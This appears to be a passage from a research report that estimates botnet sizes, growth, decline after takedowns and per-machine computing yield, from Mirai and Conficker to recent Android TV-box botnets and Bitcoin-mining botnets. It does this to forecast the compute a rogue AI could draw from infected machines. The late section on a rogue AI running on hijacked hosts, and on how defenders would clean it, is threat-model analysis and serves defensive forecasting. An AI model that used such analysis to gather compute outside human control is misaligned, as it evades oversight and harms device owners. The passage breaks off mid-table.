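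The longer a worm spreads, the more it helps to know how many hosts it can infect rather than how fast it doubles. Under logistic growth, a worm that starts on one host needs about 18 doubling times to infect half of a population of 300,000. That takes 23 hours with Mirai's doubling time of 76 minutes and under three hours with Blaster's nine minutes. After a month, both worms would have infected the whole population, so the doubling time would no longer affect the size of the botnet, but doubling the population would double it.

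The early growth rate still matters because it determines how much time defenders have. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour of its release, but according to Moore and colleagues, even the earliest blocks came long after the worm had infected almost every vulnerable host. The blocks relieved congested networks but did not limit the spread. Code Red took most of a working day to spread as widely, and Conficker B took weeks, so people had at least a chance to respond before growth ended.

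The ceiling is hard to estimate in advance, even from a count of devices that look vulnerable. In July 2016, just before the Mirai outbreak, a survey of the internet recorded the devices that offered the remote-login service through which Mirai first spread. China had 22.5 percent of these devices but only 6.5 percent of the infections in September, while Colombia had 1.7 percent of the devices and 14 percent of the infections. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the difference may reflect which manufacturers sold most in each region. Being reachable was evidently not enough to make a device vulnerable, and a forecast based on the survey would have been badly wrong for individual countries.

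After Mirai's code was published, rival operators used it to build their own botnets, but they were competing for the same devices, and the total number infected stayed near its plateau until late November. The researchers identified 33 separate groups of control servers. By mid-October, two of the newer groups had overtaken the original botnet in traffic at a large American internet provider.

### Mirai's second peak

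On November 26, 2016, a version of Mirai began infecting home routers through a flaw that earlier versions had not used. By the end of the month, the total number of infected devices briefly reached its peak of about 600,000, at least twice the earlier plateau. It began to fall after Deutsche Telekom, a German internet provider, repaired its customers' routers.

The location of the infected devices shows that the additional hosts came from a newly reachable population. Between November 25 and 27, seven of the ten networks with the most infections fell in the ranking, and European networks that had not been there before, including Eircom in Ireland and TalkTalk in Britain, took their place. If the botnet had only become better at infecting the same kinds of device, most of the growth should have appeared in the South American and Southeast Asian networks where it was already strong. The mix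 of device makers also changed abruptly, after weeks of being fairly stable.

By December 10 the European networks had dropped back down the list, and Mirai was again concentrated in its old regions. Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that the routers with the new flaw had been mostly in Europe and that prompt repairs had removed them from the botnet. The devices behind the earlier plateau had other weaknesses, which those repairs did not fix.

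The botnet did not gain even all of this population. Bursztein reports that the new version hit 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers, 50% more than Mirai's worldwide peak. It was badly written and knocked the routers offline while trying to infect them. Daniel Kaye, the British man who pleaded guilty to the attack, told the court that he had wanted to control the routers quietly and had never meant them to stop working. Those 900,000 routers therefore do not count as gains in a forecast of computing power.

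A ceiling therefore lasts only as long as the set of vulnerable hosts stays the same. Conficker and Mirai both grew past their first plateau within days after a version appeared that could reach machines the earlier one couldn't, and this growth could not have been predicted from the earlier rate. A fix can lower the ceiling just as abruptly, but it protects only the machines that receive it. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, written nearly ten years after Mirai's source code was released, reports that devices with factory-set passwords are still widely exposed on the internet.

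## How large are the botnets of 2025 and 2026, and how did they get there?

The largest botnets of 2025 and 2026 consist mostly of cheap Android television boxes. Researchers estimated that several of these botnets had between half a million and two million devices, and Google estimated that BadBox 2.0 had more than ten million. Many of the boxes already contained malware when their owners bought them. A botnet that relies on preinstalled malware grows only as fast as people buy the boxes, which is far slower than the fastest worms spread. The Kimwolf botnet grew much faster because it took over devices that were already in people's homes.

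### The reported sizes

Most of the counts come from companies that defend networks. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* covers a botnet that set records for denial-of-service attacks in 2025. *Kimwolf Exposed* and *Long Live The Vo1d Botnet*, both from the Chinese security firm QiAnXin XLab, each describe a botnet of television boxes. Krebs on Security (2026) adds a second count of Kimwolf, from Synthient, a startup that tracks networks renting out home internet connections.

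Google gave its figure for BadBox 2.0 in a complaint to a federal court in New York, which Jessica Lyons quoted in The Register. Its figure for XCPE comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026). The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (2026) reports a smaller botnet from November 2026.

| Botnet | Reported size | Date of figure | Devices | Reported growth | Source of the count |
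|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo1d | About 800,000 addresses a day, with a peak of nearly 1.6 million | January to February 2025 | Android television boxes | New version first found in late November 2024 | QiAnXin XLab, in SecurityWeek |
| BadBox 2.0 | More than 10 million devices | April 2025 | Television boxes, tablets, projectors, car entertainment systems | Started after October 2023 | Google, quoted by Lyons |
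| Aisuru | About 500,000 hosts | Autumn 2025 | Internet-connected household devices | Doubled in four weeks | Cloudflare |
| Kimwolf | 1.8 to 2 million devices | December 2025 to January 2026 | Mostly Android television boxes | Almost doubled in a week in early December 2025 | XLab and Synthient, in Krebs on Security |
| XCPE | More than 1.3 million devices | November 2026 | Mostly television boxes | Not reported | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
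| GreedyRat | More than 100,000 active devices a day | November 2026 | Android television boxes | Not reported | Researchers, in The Hacker News |

Kimwolf shows how uncertain even the better figures are. XLab had seen 2.7 million addresses connected with it, but warned that this did not mean 2.7 million devices, because devices change addresses. A shorter count can miss devices, because people switch their boxes off at night, which comes at different times in different time zones. Synthient's two million was also a count of addresses, taken over one week in late December. Akamai, a network company that helped police disrupt Aisuru and Kimwolf, gives 1 million to 4 million devices for the two together. The US Justice Department's total for these two and two other botnets is more than three million, according to FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026).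 About two million is a reasonable estimate for Kimwolf, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

XLab measured Vo1d by registering domain names that the infected boxes look up, a form of sinkholing. Its count peaked at nearly 1.6 million boxes in January 2025, up from the 1.3 million that the security firm Doctor Web had reported the previous September. The two figures don't reliably measure growth, because they come from different firms and cover different versions of the malware. When XLab measured the older version, it found only about 5,000 boxes a day still active. The operators may have moved their old boxes to the new version or infected new ones, and the totals don't show which.

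Vo1d's size also changed for reasons unrelated to infection. The Hacker News' *Vo1d Botnet* (2025) reports that the number of infected boxes in India jumped from 3,901 to 217,771. According to Tom's Guide's *Millions of Android TVs hijacked in massive botnet*, XLab attributes the jump to the operators leasing boxes to other criminals. Leased boxes disappear from the count and reappear when the lease ends, so a growth curve fitted to the Indian figures would measure leasing rather than new infections.

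### How fast did BadBox grow?

In her account of Google's lawsuit, Lyons mentions an earlier figure of about 74,000 devices for the first BadBox botnet. Together with the ten million in the complaint, this seems to give a growth rate. If a botnet grows from N₁ to N₂ devices in a time T, its average doubling time is:

T × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁)

Growth from 74,000 to 10 million is a factor of 135, or about 7.1 doublings. Lyons dates the first figure to late 2022, about 29 months before April 2025, which gives a doubling time of about four months. However, the 74,000 comes from HUMAN Security's announcement *HUMAN Disrupts Digital Supply Chain Threat Actor Scheme Originating from China* (October 2023). Counting from that month gives 18 months and a doubling time of about two and a half months.

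The shorter of these doubling times is roughly 1,500 times Mirai's 76 minutes, 12,000 times Blaster's nine minutes, and nearly 800,000 times the 8.5 seconds published for Slammer. But those three figures describe early growth, while BadBox's is an average over a long period. Mirai's average doubling time over most of its first day was nearly eight hours, and BadBox's was more than 200 times as long.

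More seriously, the two figures in the BadBox calculation describe different botnets. According to HUMAN Security, the operators started BadBox 2.0 after the October 2023 report, with new tactics and new targets. The first botnet's 74,000 devices are therefore a doubtful starting point for measuring the second's growth.

Claremont Graduate University's *BADBOX 2.0 Case Study* (2025) gives researchers' estimate for a date between those two, more than a million infected devices as of January 2025. Taken at face value, the three figures imply that BadBox gained about 2,000 devices a day for 15 months and then about 100,000 a day for three. Sales of television boxes are unlikely to have risen 50-fold in one winter. The jump much more likely reflects a change in counting, especially as Google maintains Android and runs a large advertising network, and could probably detect infected devices that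 HUMAN could not.

The ten million figure is also closer to a count of all devices ever infected than to a count of those active at one time. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* issued by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in June 2025 refers to a botnet that "has infected more than ten million devices", but it also describes one group of defendants as operating a botnet made up of only some of these devices, without giving a number. A doubling time of a few months is plausible for BadBox, but the published counts don't support a more precise estimate.

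### Growth through sales

The logistic equation assumes that infected hosts infect others, so early in an outbreak, a worm with twice as many hosts gains new ones twice as fast. A television box that leaves the factory with malware on it need not infect anything. The botnet gains one device each time somebody buys and connects a box, however many it already has.

This makes growth closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve. Suppose shops sell 10,000 infected boxes every day. The botnet would take ten days to grow from 100,000 boxes to 200,000, but 100 days to grow from one million to two million. Because the doubling time lengthens as the botnet grows, a forecast that extended an early doubling time would be too high.

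Devices became part of BadBox 2.0 in three ways, according to Claremont Graduate University. Some came with the malware already installed, some downloaded it when their owners first switched them on, and others got it from an app their owners installed from an unofficial store. When HUMAN bought devices from online retailers for its investigation of the first BadBox, 80 percent of them were infected.

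In XCPE's case, Google concluded that the manufacturer, Videostrong, had deliberately built the malware into the boxes and sold criminals access to them. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that boxes from another brand, MECOOL, contained the same malware. These boxes became far more popular in 2023, after a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers recommended them. Superbox, a similar product, found customers through influencers who praised its hundreds of pirated channels.

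Botnets of this kind can become large because new sales keep adding infected boxes. Code Red could infect only servers with one particular flaw, and their number fell as owners repaired them, whereas the number of infected television boxes in use can rise for years. Owners also have trouble removing the malware. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but a box with BadBox fetches its instructions again even after a factory reset. Since the boxes do not have to scan the internet for victims, a network telescope may never detect them.

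Kimwolf is an exception to this slow growth. It spread through IPIDEA, a network that already had access to devices in millions of homes. Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, said in early December 2025 that Kimwolf had almost doubled in a week. After defenders took down its control servers, he saw it grow from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. It averaged about 700 devices a minute, roughly a third of Code Red's peak rate, though many of the devices had presumably been part of Kimwolf before the takedown.

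Building up a population of infected devices can therefore take much longer than gaining control of it. Manufacturers and retailers spent years putting the boxes into homes, and Kimwolf's operators then took over a large number of them within weeks. The takeover depended on a weakness in IPIDEA's service that the company appears to have fixed that December.

### Residential proxy networks

IPIDEA is a residential proxy network, a service that sells access to home internet connections. A customer's traffic passes through a device in somebody's home, so it reaches websites from that home's IP address instead of the customer's. The reported sizes of these networks are much larger than those of most botnets, and IPIDEA advertised more than 100 million connections worldwide. According to SecurityBrief Asia's *Google disrupts IPIDEA's global hijacked device network* (2026), IPIDEA used smartphones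 and desktop computers as well as television boxes.

Such figures are not comparable with counts of infected machines. IPIDEA's came from its own advertising, and a company that sells connections has an obvious reason to claim a lot of them. The total probably also counts some machines more than once, because customers buy addresses and a machine's address can change. Google Threat Intelligence Group estimates only "at least 2 million devices" for NetNut, another of the largest networks, in *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026), and calls estimating the size of these networks "extremely challenging".

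The networks also sell capacity to one another, so a single device can appear in several totals. Google found parts of NetNut's software designed for BadBox 2.0, and Krebs on Security names NetNut among the services whose software XCPE boxes downloaded. One television box could therefore count towards BadBox 2.0, XCPE and NetNut, so the sum of the published figures is not a reliable count of infected devices.

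Some of the people whose connections are for sale agreed to it, at least nominally, by installing an app that pays them for unused bandwidth, so their devices are not part of a botnet as defined here. Proxy network customers also normally can use only a device's connection and cannot run programs on it, and a device that only passes on traffic adds nothing to a forecast of computing power.

In the XCPE case, Google expected its action to cut off at least 10 million compromised devices in addition to the 1.3 million boxes. The 10 million belonged to the networks of Videostrong's criminal customers, who also distributed their software in other ways, so that figure does not measure XCPE's size. XCPE may well have been larger than 1.3 million, however, because Brundage called that number "highly conservative".

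### What the boxes are worth

The boxes in the Kimwolf botnet sell for $40 to $400. Claremont Graduate University's list of models infected with BadBox 2.0 includes boxes built around the Allwinner H616 and H618 and the Rockchip 3328. All three chips have four Cortex-A53 cores, a low-power design that the chip company Arm introduced in 2012. They can play video but are far less powerful than the hardware that large AI models run on.

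The operators hardly used the processors. They sold access to the boxes' internet connections, loaded advertisements in hidden browser windows to collect the advertising money, and created accounts on online marketplaces. Kimwolf's boxes also took part in denial-of-service attacks. Aisuru had specialised in such attacks, but in October 2025 Krebs on Security reported that its operators had turned to renting out home connections, which made more money and attracted less attention.

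Cloudflare measured Aisuru's record attack at 29.7 terabits per second. If all 500,000 hosts took part, each sent an average of about 59 megabits per second, which a fast home connection can carry.

BadBox 2.0's operators could install any program on the boxes, and they had every reason to pick the most profitable one. They mostly chose work that depends on having many home IP addresses, which suggests that the boxes' computing power was worth less to them than the addresses. A second-hand server would be a better computer than any of these boxes, but it could not pass for thousands of different households.

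### Has peak size risen since 2008?

A selective list of botnets suggests steady growth. Srizbi, which sent spam in 2007 and 2008, had about 450,000 machines at its peak, according to HotHardware's *Google Gimps Huge Glupteba Botnet That Infects A Million Windows PCs*. Mirai reached about 600,000 devices in 2016. Glupteba, the subject of a 2021 Google lawsuit, had around a million. RSOCKS, a proxy botnet, had "millions", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2022). Later, Vo1d had 1.6 million and BadBox 2.0 had more than ten million.

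Conficker does not fit this trend. The Rendon Group estimated its size at 5 to 13 million computers at the end of 2009, so BadBox 2.0 may be no larger than Conficker was 16 years earlier. The Conficker Working Group recorded over 5.5 million active addresses on one day in July 2009, about three and a half times Vo1d's peak by the same kind of count.

Changes in counting could account for the rest of the apparent growth. BadBox 2.0's figure is about 22 times Srizbi's, and the choice of counting method alone changed Torpig's figure by a factor of about 25.

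Botnets of more than a million devices seem to have become more common. Researchers have reported at least four since September 2024: Vo1d, BadBox 2.0, Kimwolf and XCPE. Some of this may be double counting, because all four draw on the same kinds of cheap Android device. Google and others are probably also finding more of these botnets because they are looking more closely.

The internet has far more devices than it did in 2009, so if the largest botnets are still about the size of Conficker, they hold a smaller share of the world's machines. The record since 2009 supports forecasting a peak of several million devices for the very largest botnets and one or two million for other large ones, and it gives little reason to assume that the maximum will keep rising. The kind of device has changed more than the number, from Windows computers in Conficker to mostly television boxes in the recent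 botnets.

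## How quickly do botnets shrink once defenders act?

Defenders can cut a botnet off from its operator in a day, but the infections usually take months or years to disappear. Mirai fell from about 600,000 devices to about 100,000 in the three months after its peak. Conficker kept spreading for well over a year while its author did not control most of it, and then shrank by 37 percent a year in the median country.

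### Gains and losses

A botnet's size is the number of machines it has gained minus the number it has lost, or G(t) − L(t) in the formula for usable compute. Suppose a botnet gains 10,000 machines a day and loses 5 percent of those it has. It will level off at 200,000 machines, where it loses 10,000 a day, as many as it gains. If defenders double the loss rate to 10 percent, the botnet will shrink to 100,000 and stay there. It will shrink towards zero only if it stops gaining machines. A loss of 5 percent a day would then halve it about every two weeks.

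A botnet can stay about the same size even while individual infections are short-lived. Mozi is a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices that appeared in 2019. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen found that half of its infections in 2025 lasted less than 10.5 hours and that the average was about two days. The number of infected devices still stayed fairly stable, averaging 12,501 a day, so Mozi must have been gaining thousands of infections a day. Some of these were probably repeat infections of the same devices, because a device that loses the malware and catches it again gets a new identifier.

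Hosts leave a botnet for many reasons, and some losses last longer than others. Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the device vulnerable to reinfection. A patch removes the weakness, so it reduces the vulnerable population as well as the botnet. Owners also replace old hardware, and internet providers block a botnet's traffic or disconnect infected customers.

Rival malware can also shrink a botnet. Mirai shut down competing programs on the devices it infected, including other versions of Mirai. One operator then loses the machine to another, although nobody has cleaned it. When police seize a botnet's servers, the malware also stays on the infected machines, but the operator can no longer use them.

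### Mirai's fall

Mirai shrank from a peak of about 600,000 devices at the end of November 2016 to about 100,000 at the end of February 2017, halving every five weeks on average. The early decline was mostly due to the loss of the European routers that had caused the peak. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that these routers did not all disappear at once because some may have needed a restart before the repair took effect. The older part of the botnet shrank more slowly, halving about every eight weeks if it still had 300,000 devices at the end of November.

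Between September 21, 2016, and February 28, 2017, the number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network, which had the most at the start, fell by 38,589, or 98.5 percent. The number fell by 90.2 percent at VNPT in Vietnam and by 80.2 percent at Claro in Brazil. These three networks accounted for about 30 percent of all the devices the botnet lost.

Mirai was still spreading elsewhere. Telefónica de Argentina went from about 100 infected devices to nearly 3,400. But the networks where Mirai grew gained only 10,500 infected devices in total, while the others lost 232,698.

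Antonakakis and colleagues thought that some network operators might have acted against the botnet. This is a plausible explanation for the drop at Telefónica Colombia, since tens of thousands of customers are unlikely to have replaced or repaired their devices on their own within five months. Arrests explain little of the botnet's decline, because police arrested the suspected Deutsche Telekom attacker only five days before the measurements ended.

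The 98.5 percent figure may overstate how many devices were clean. The network telescope detected Mirai by its scanning, so infected devices would have disappeared from the count if their internet provider blocked outgoing scans. Devices taken over by rival malware would also have disappeared if that malware scanned differently.

### Six years of Conficker

Conficker is a better case for measuring clean-up because its author had stopped trying to keep it going. Asghari and colleagues used sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to follow the worm in 62 countries. They divided each country's hourly address count by its number of broadband subscribers. They also discarded the 10% of weekly values furthest from the median of the surrounding two months. Most were sudden drops followed by a full recovery, usually because a sinkhole had been out of service.

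Their model describes each country with logistic growth up to a peak and exponential decay after it. The second part is:

bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − p))

Here H is the number of infected machines at the peak, p is the date of the peak, and γ is the rate of decline per week. The model fitted the data for all 62 countries with an R² of at least 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. Standard epidemic models fitted less well. The simplest assumes that no machine is infected twice, but reinfection was a major problem for some companies.

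The median rate of decline, γ, was 0.009 per week, or 37 percent a year. At that rate a botnet takes about a year and a half to halve. The decline was about 23 percent a year in the slowest countries and more than 50 percent in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of the study. DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* reports that more than 700,000 addresses were still contacting the sinkholes nearly seven years after the worm appeared.

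Conficker infections peaked around the end of 2010 in most countries. By then Microsoft's patch was two years old and the Conficker Working Group had long since cut the author off from most of the infected machines, but neither measure had stopped the worm from spreading. Arrests connected with Conficker came in mid-2011, after the decline had begun. Asghari and colleagues concluded that the worm had probably run out of vulnerable machines, and that companies may finally have stopped it from reinfecting their networks.

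The decline was also smooth. A campaign that cleaned many machines at once would have caused a sudden drop, but the researchers found only one large drop, in China in late 2010. Even that may have been a measurement artefact, since some Chinese machines could have moved to a newer type of internet address that the sinkholes did not record.

Conficker must have lost some machines because their owners bought new computers or installed a newer version of Windows. Yet in many countries it declined more slowly than the market share of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it infected. The owners of infected machines were apparently slower to upgrade than other people. A forecast based on the average life of a computer would therefore underestimate how long a botnet would last.

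Countries differed more in Conficker's peak infection rate than in how fast infections fell. The peak ranged from 0.01 percent of broadband subscribers to over 1 percent. Two factors, software piracy and the level of computer and internet development, explained 78 percent of the variation after an adjustment for the share of people using XP or Vista. Countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those of similar countries with low piracy. Users of unlicensed Windows often turn off automatic updates, which prevent infections and remove them.

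### National clean-up programmes

By late 2011, Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had national programmes for cleaning infected computers. Finland had run a similar system since 2005. A typical programme collected data on infections, passed it to internet providers so they could warn their customers, and offered help through a website or call centre.

Asghari and colleagues expected Conficker to disappear faster in countries with programmes than in those without, but found no clear evidence that it did. The difference in rates of decline had a p-value of 0.54, meaning that if the programmes had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time. They found no clear benefit for growth rates or peaks either.

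The programmes mainly worked through internet providers, and most of the infected machines were on the networks of consumer providers. In Germany, for example, these networks had 89 percent of the infections in 2010. The data therefore ruled out the explanation that the infected machines were somewhere else, such as in companies or universities.

Another possibility was that the programmes had ignored Conficker. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had sent the data to providers, but the providers may not have acted on it, because a botnet without an operator seemed harmless. Two North American providers that did warn customers said that some ignored repeated messages and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm.

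The study fairly convincingly rules out a large and rapid effect from organised clean-up, which a forecast of heavy losses in the first months would require. It could have missed a modest effect, because only a few countries had programmes and staff in Germany said that much of the country's response had taken place before its centre opened. In the Netherlands, the share of infections on consumer providers' networks fell from 72 percent in 2010 to 37 percent in 2013, so clean-up was faster on those networks than on others. Finland had low infection rates throughout.

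### Takedowns before and after

Few takedowns have comparable counts from before and after. For Mozi, Mohammed and colleagues compared their own count with those of earlier researchers. The US Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) gives a combined size for four botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf. Cloudflare (2026) counted very large attacks in the months around the police action. Martin's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (2026) describes an operation against a botnet active since at least 2003. The most recent case is Gootloader, malware that US authorities blame for ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims. Phillips's *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (2026) reported the case on November 12.

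| Botnet or malware | Action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozi | An update replaced the malware, late 2023 | About 17,000 hosts a day in 2022 | 12,501 hosts a day in 2025 |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | Police seized domains and servers, March 2026 | More than 3 million devices; fewer than 135 attacks above 1 terabit per second in January to March | 805 such attacks in April to June; 251 in July to September |
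| Sality | Defenders redirected the infected computers to their own systems, August 2026 | More than 15,000 computers in contact with the operators | The same computers cut off but still infected |
| Gootloader | Authorities removed the malware and seized domains, November 2026 | More than 100 infected servers | Malware removed from those servers |

Mozi survived the 2023 update that many people described as its end. Nobody knows for certain who sent the update. Two years later, the botnet's daily count was only about a quarter lower than in 2022, though the two figures come from different teams. They do not show how far Mozi fell in the first weeks after the update, so it may have collapsed and then partly recovered.

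Either way, the botnet was still gaining hosts without an operator. In September 2025, infected addresses at one Pakistani provider jumped from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues found no new version of the malware and suspected that somebody had connected a batch of old, vulnerable devices. Cleaning existing devices could not prevent this, because the new ones had the same weaknesses.

The effect of the March 2026 seizures is hard to judge. Cloudflare links the police action to the drop to 251 attacks, but attacks had first increased more than sixfold in the quarter immediately after it, and 251 was still nearly twice the first-quarter figure. New botnets, including Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot, had also appeared. Attack counts also measure how operators use their machines, so three million devices could stop attacking and still be infected.

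After 23 years, Sality's operators lost access to more than 15,000 infected computers at once. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* describes finding and cleaning those machines as a longer task that was just beginning. The Gootloader operation cleaned a little over a hundred machines, which is little evidence that authorities could clean the millions in the largest botnets.

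### WannaCry's kill switch

Sometimes a worm stops for reasons that have little to do with its design or with organised defence. WannaCry, a 2017 worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, checked for an unregistered web address and stopped running if the address responded. A security researcher registered the address to study the worm and accidentally halted the attack, after seven hours according to Halstead and Righetti. This did not restore the files that WannaCry had already encrypted.

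If the researcher had registered the address a day later, the same worm could have infected many more machines, so the number it did infect is a poor guide to how many were vulnerable. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage, and that a worst-case version of WannaCry or NotPetya, another 2017 worm, could have caused around $100 billion. The kill switch alone does not explain the difference, because the worst cases also allow for other changes to the code, and damage does not rise in proportion to the number of infected machines.

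The effect of a lucky halt depends on how fast the worm spreads. Slammer infected 90 percent of its vulnerable hosts within ten minutes, so stopping it after seven hours would have made almost no difference to its size. Mirai had reached at most a third of its later plateau after 20 hours, so stopping it at hour seven would have prevented most of its growth.

Botnets can also shrink because their operators make mistakes. In February 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Kimwolf had lost more than 600,000 infected systems through its operators' error, about as many as Mirai had at its peak. Kimwolf had held roughly two million devices a month earlier, so it lost perhaps 30 percent of them. A forecaster can assign such errors a probability, but including them in the ordinary loss rate would be misleading because most botnets will not have one in any given month.

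### Losing control and cleaning machines

An infected machine that no longer receives commands is as useless to a criminal operator as one that has been cleaned. Defenders therefore concentrate on cutting off the operator's control. They can often do this by seizing a few servers or domain names, though the malware stays on the machines. In July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of domains associated with the proxy service NetNut, which security firms had connected to the Popa botnet. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) put that botnet at two million or more devices.

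Many machines can stay infected after such an action. Police and researchers disrupted GameOver Zeus, another botnet, in June 2014, according to CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*. Over six weeks at the end of that year, its sinkhole still recorded nearly 1.9 million IP addresses. Asghari and colleagues found that 15 percent of these also appeared in Conficker's logs, or 6 percent when they compared the lists day by day. Both figures are uncertain because computers' IP addresses change, but the overlap suggests that some owners left their computers exposed to repeated infection.

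A rogue AI running on the infected machines would make its own decisions, so seizing a control server would reduce its computing power only if its copies depended on that server. Cleaning the machines would reduce it either way. For software that needs no operator, L(t) should count hosts that owners have cleaned, replaced or switched off. It should also count hosts that providers have disconnected, if the software needs a connection to work, but not hosts that have only lost contact with an operator.

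Conficker's author lost control of most of the botnet within months, but the number of infected machines kept rising until about the end of 2010. At the median rate of decline, that number would then have taken almost five years to fall by 90 percent.

These slow rates may not apply to a rogue AI. Conficker's remaining infections seemed harmless, so providers had little reason to spend money on removing them. An AI model would put a heavy load on its host's processor and memory, so owners would be more likely to notice it, and defenders would probably treat it as an emergency. They might also have AI tools. Deutsche Telekom's response is the more relevant precedent, because its customers had lost their internet connections, which gave the company a strong reason to repair the routers quickly.

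The measured rates vary widely. Over one month, a botnet would lose about 4 percent of its machines at the median Conficker rate and about 45 percent at Mirai's average rate after its peak. At Mirai's rate, fewer than one machine in a thousand would remain after a year, but this assumes that every host is as easy to clean as the German routers and that the software finds no new hosts. Mozi was still finding new hosts two years after its takedown.

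## How much computing power have stolen machines yielded?

In the formula for usable compute, c is the average amount each host contributes. The closest evidence comes from botnets that mined cryptocurrency, and they yielded little per machine. In 2013 the machines in one botnet averaged 3.75 million mining guesses a second, slightly fewer than a cheap desktop computer could make. In early 2018 a botnet of more than half a million machines, most of them servers, earned its operators about 1.6 cents per machine per day.

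### Why mining is the closest precedent

Most botnets are poor evidence of how much computing power stolen machines can yield, because their operators hardly used the processors. Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues explained why in their slides for *Botcoin* (2014), a study of botnets that mined Bitcoin. Spam and click fraud (faking clicks on advertisements) make money from unique internet addresses, while mining makes money from computing power. Cryptojacking, the use of other people's machines to mine without permission, therefore gave criminals a reason to get as much computation as they could out of every machine.

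A cryptocurrency is digital money whose transactions are listed in a shared public ledger, the blockchain. Miners compete to add the next batch of transactions. A miner's computer combines the batch with a trial number, runs the result through a function that outputs a random-looking number, and checks whether that output is below a target. No shortcut is known, so the computer keeps guessing. The first miner to succeed receives new coins. The hash rate is the number of guesses per second, which researchers often give in millions (MH/s).

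At the mining difficulty of August 2017, a desktop making 10 million guesses a second could expect to wait more than 10 million years to win a reward. Miners therefore join pools, which combine their work and divide the rewards in proportion to each member's contribution.

Mining through pools leaves unusually good records. Anyone can look up the payments to a Bitcoin address, and some pools publish each member's hash rate. Machines that change IP addresses inflate counts of a botnet's size, but they don't inflate its hash rate, because pools pay only for completed work.

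### The Bitcoin botnets

*Using Crypto-currencies to Measure Financial Activities and Uncover Potential Identities of Actors* (Huang, 2017) reprints the full study. The researchers identified more than 2,000 programs that mined Bitcoin on infected machines and extracted the programs' account names. Some mining pool operators told them which Bitcoin addresses received the payments, and they added up the mining income in the Bitcoin ledger.

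The researchers estimated the number of infected machines from a large antivirus company's data. For each country, they multiplied the share of the company's customers who had the malware by the number of computers there. They expected the results to be too low, partly because computers without antivirus software are more likely to have malware.

The operations in the study earned at least $118,000, or about 4,500 bitcoins, mostly in 2012 and 2013. This total seems to leave out DLoad.asia, one of the earliest. A pool operator recalled payments to it of at least 10,000 bitcoins, when each was worth about a dollar. The botnets together never mined more than 0.4 percent of a day's new bitcoins.

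Income is a poor measure of computing power, because it also depends on the price of the coin and on how many other people are mining. Huang and colleagues give the daily income in dollars as:

86,400 × R × D × U

Here 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day, R is the hash rate in MH/s, D is the expected number of bitcoins per million guesses, and U is the price of a bitcoin in dollars. On November 30, 2013, D was 8.22 × 10⁻¹² and U was about $1,100, so each MH/s earned about 0.08 cents a day. A low-end computer, at about 4 MH/s, would have earned 0.3 cents a day. Through most of 2012 the same computer could have earned more than a cent a day. Earnings fell because other miners had bought chips made only for mining, and Bitcoin automatically becomes harder to mine as the total hash rate rises.

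The formula also shows that machines can contribute very unequally. In one of the study's examples, 10,000 low-end computers would have earned $31 a day. If one in ten also had a graphics card capable of 100 MH/s, those thousand cards would have added about $75 a day, and a tenth of the machines would have supplied about 70 percent of the computation. The average yield per machine can therefore be far from the actual yield of nearly every machine in the botnet.

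### A worked example: BMControl

BMControl was a botnet concentrated in Bulgaria and Turkey that mined Bitcoin from May 2012 to May 2013. Its machines fetched their instructions from public web pages with visit counters, from which Huang and colleagues estimated that around 16,000 machines were online each day. They put the average at 3.75 MH/s per machine, which implies a total of about 60,000 MH/s:

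60,000 MH/s ÷ 16,000 machines = 3.75 MH/s per machine

That is close to the 4 MH/s of a low-end computer. A newer computer without a separate graphics card could manage about 20 MH/s, and the best graphics card about 500 MH/s. The average BMControl machine was therefore either old or mining for only part of the day. The botnet's hash rate did follow a daily cycle and was lowest at about 3:00 UTC, early morning in Bulgaria.

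The yield per machine depends heavily on which machines are counted. The antivirus data gave an estimate of about 204,000 infected machines, nearly 13 times the number online each day. Dividing BMControl's computing power by that estimate would lower the yield to about 0.3 MH/s per machine. A forecast can use either yield if it is multiplied by the matching count. Multiplying the yield per online machine by the number of infected machines would overstate BMControl's computing power nearly 13-fold.

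The estimate also combines figures from different times. The visit counts come from August 2013, after the botnet had switched to another currency, while the hash rate is the last one recorded for Bitcoin. If the number of machines changed in between, the yield is wrong by the same factor. The botnet had also been much less productive earlier, since the researchers assumed an average of about 10,000 MH/s over the year when they estimated its electricity use.

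### Yields in larger botnets

The same division is possible for several other botnets, but the results are less reliable. Huang and colleagues obtained the figures for Zenica and for the main part of DLoad.asia from pool operators, who had counted internet addresses. The security company Symantec calculated the ZeroAccess income. Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators* gives the income for Smominru, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Over 500,000 Windows Machines Infected with Monero Mining Software* gives the security firm's count of machines.

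| Botnet | Count | Hash rate or income | Yield per machine or address |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMControl, 2013 | About 16,000 machines online a day | About 60,000 MH/s | 3.75 MH/s |
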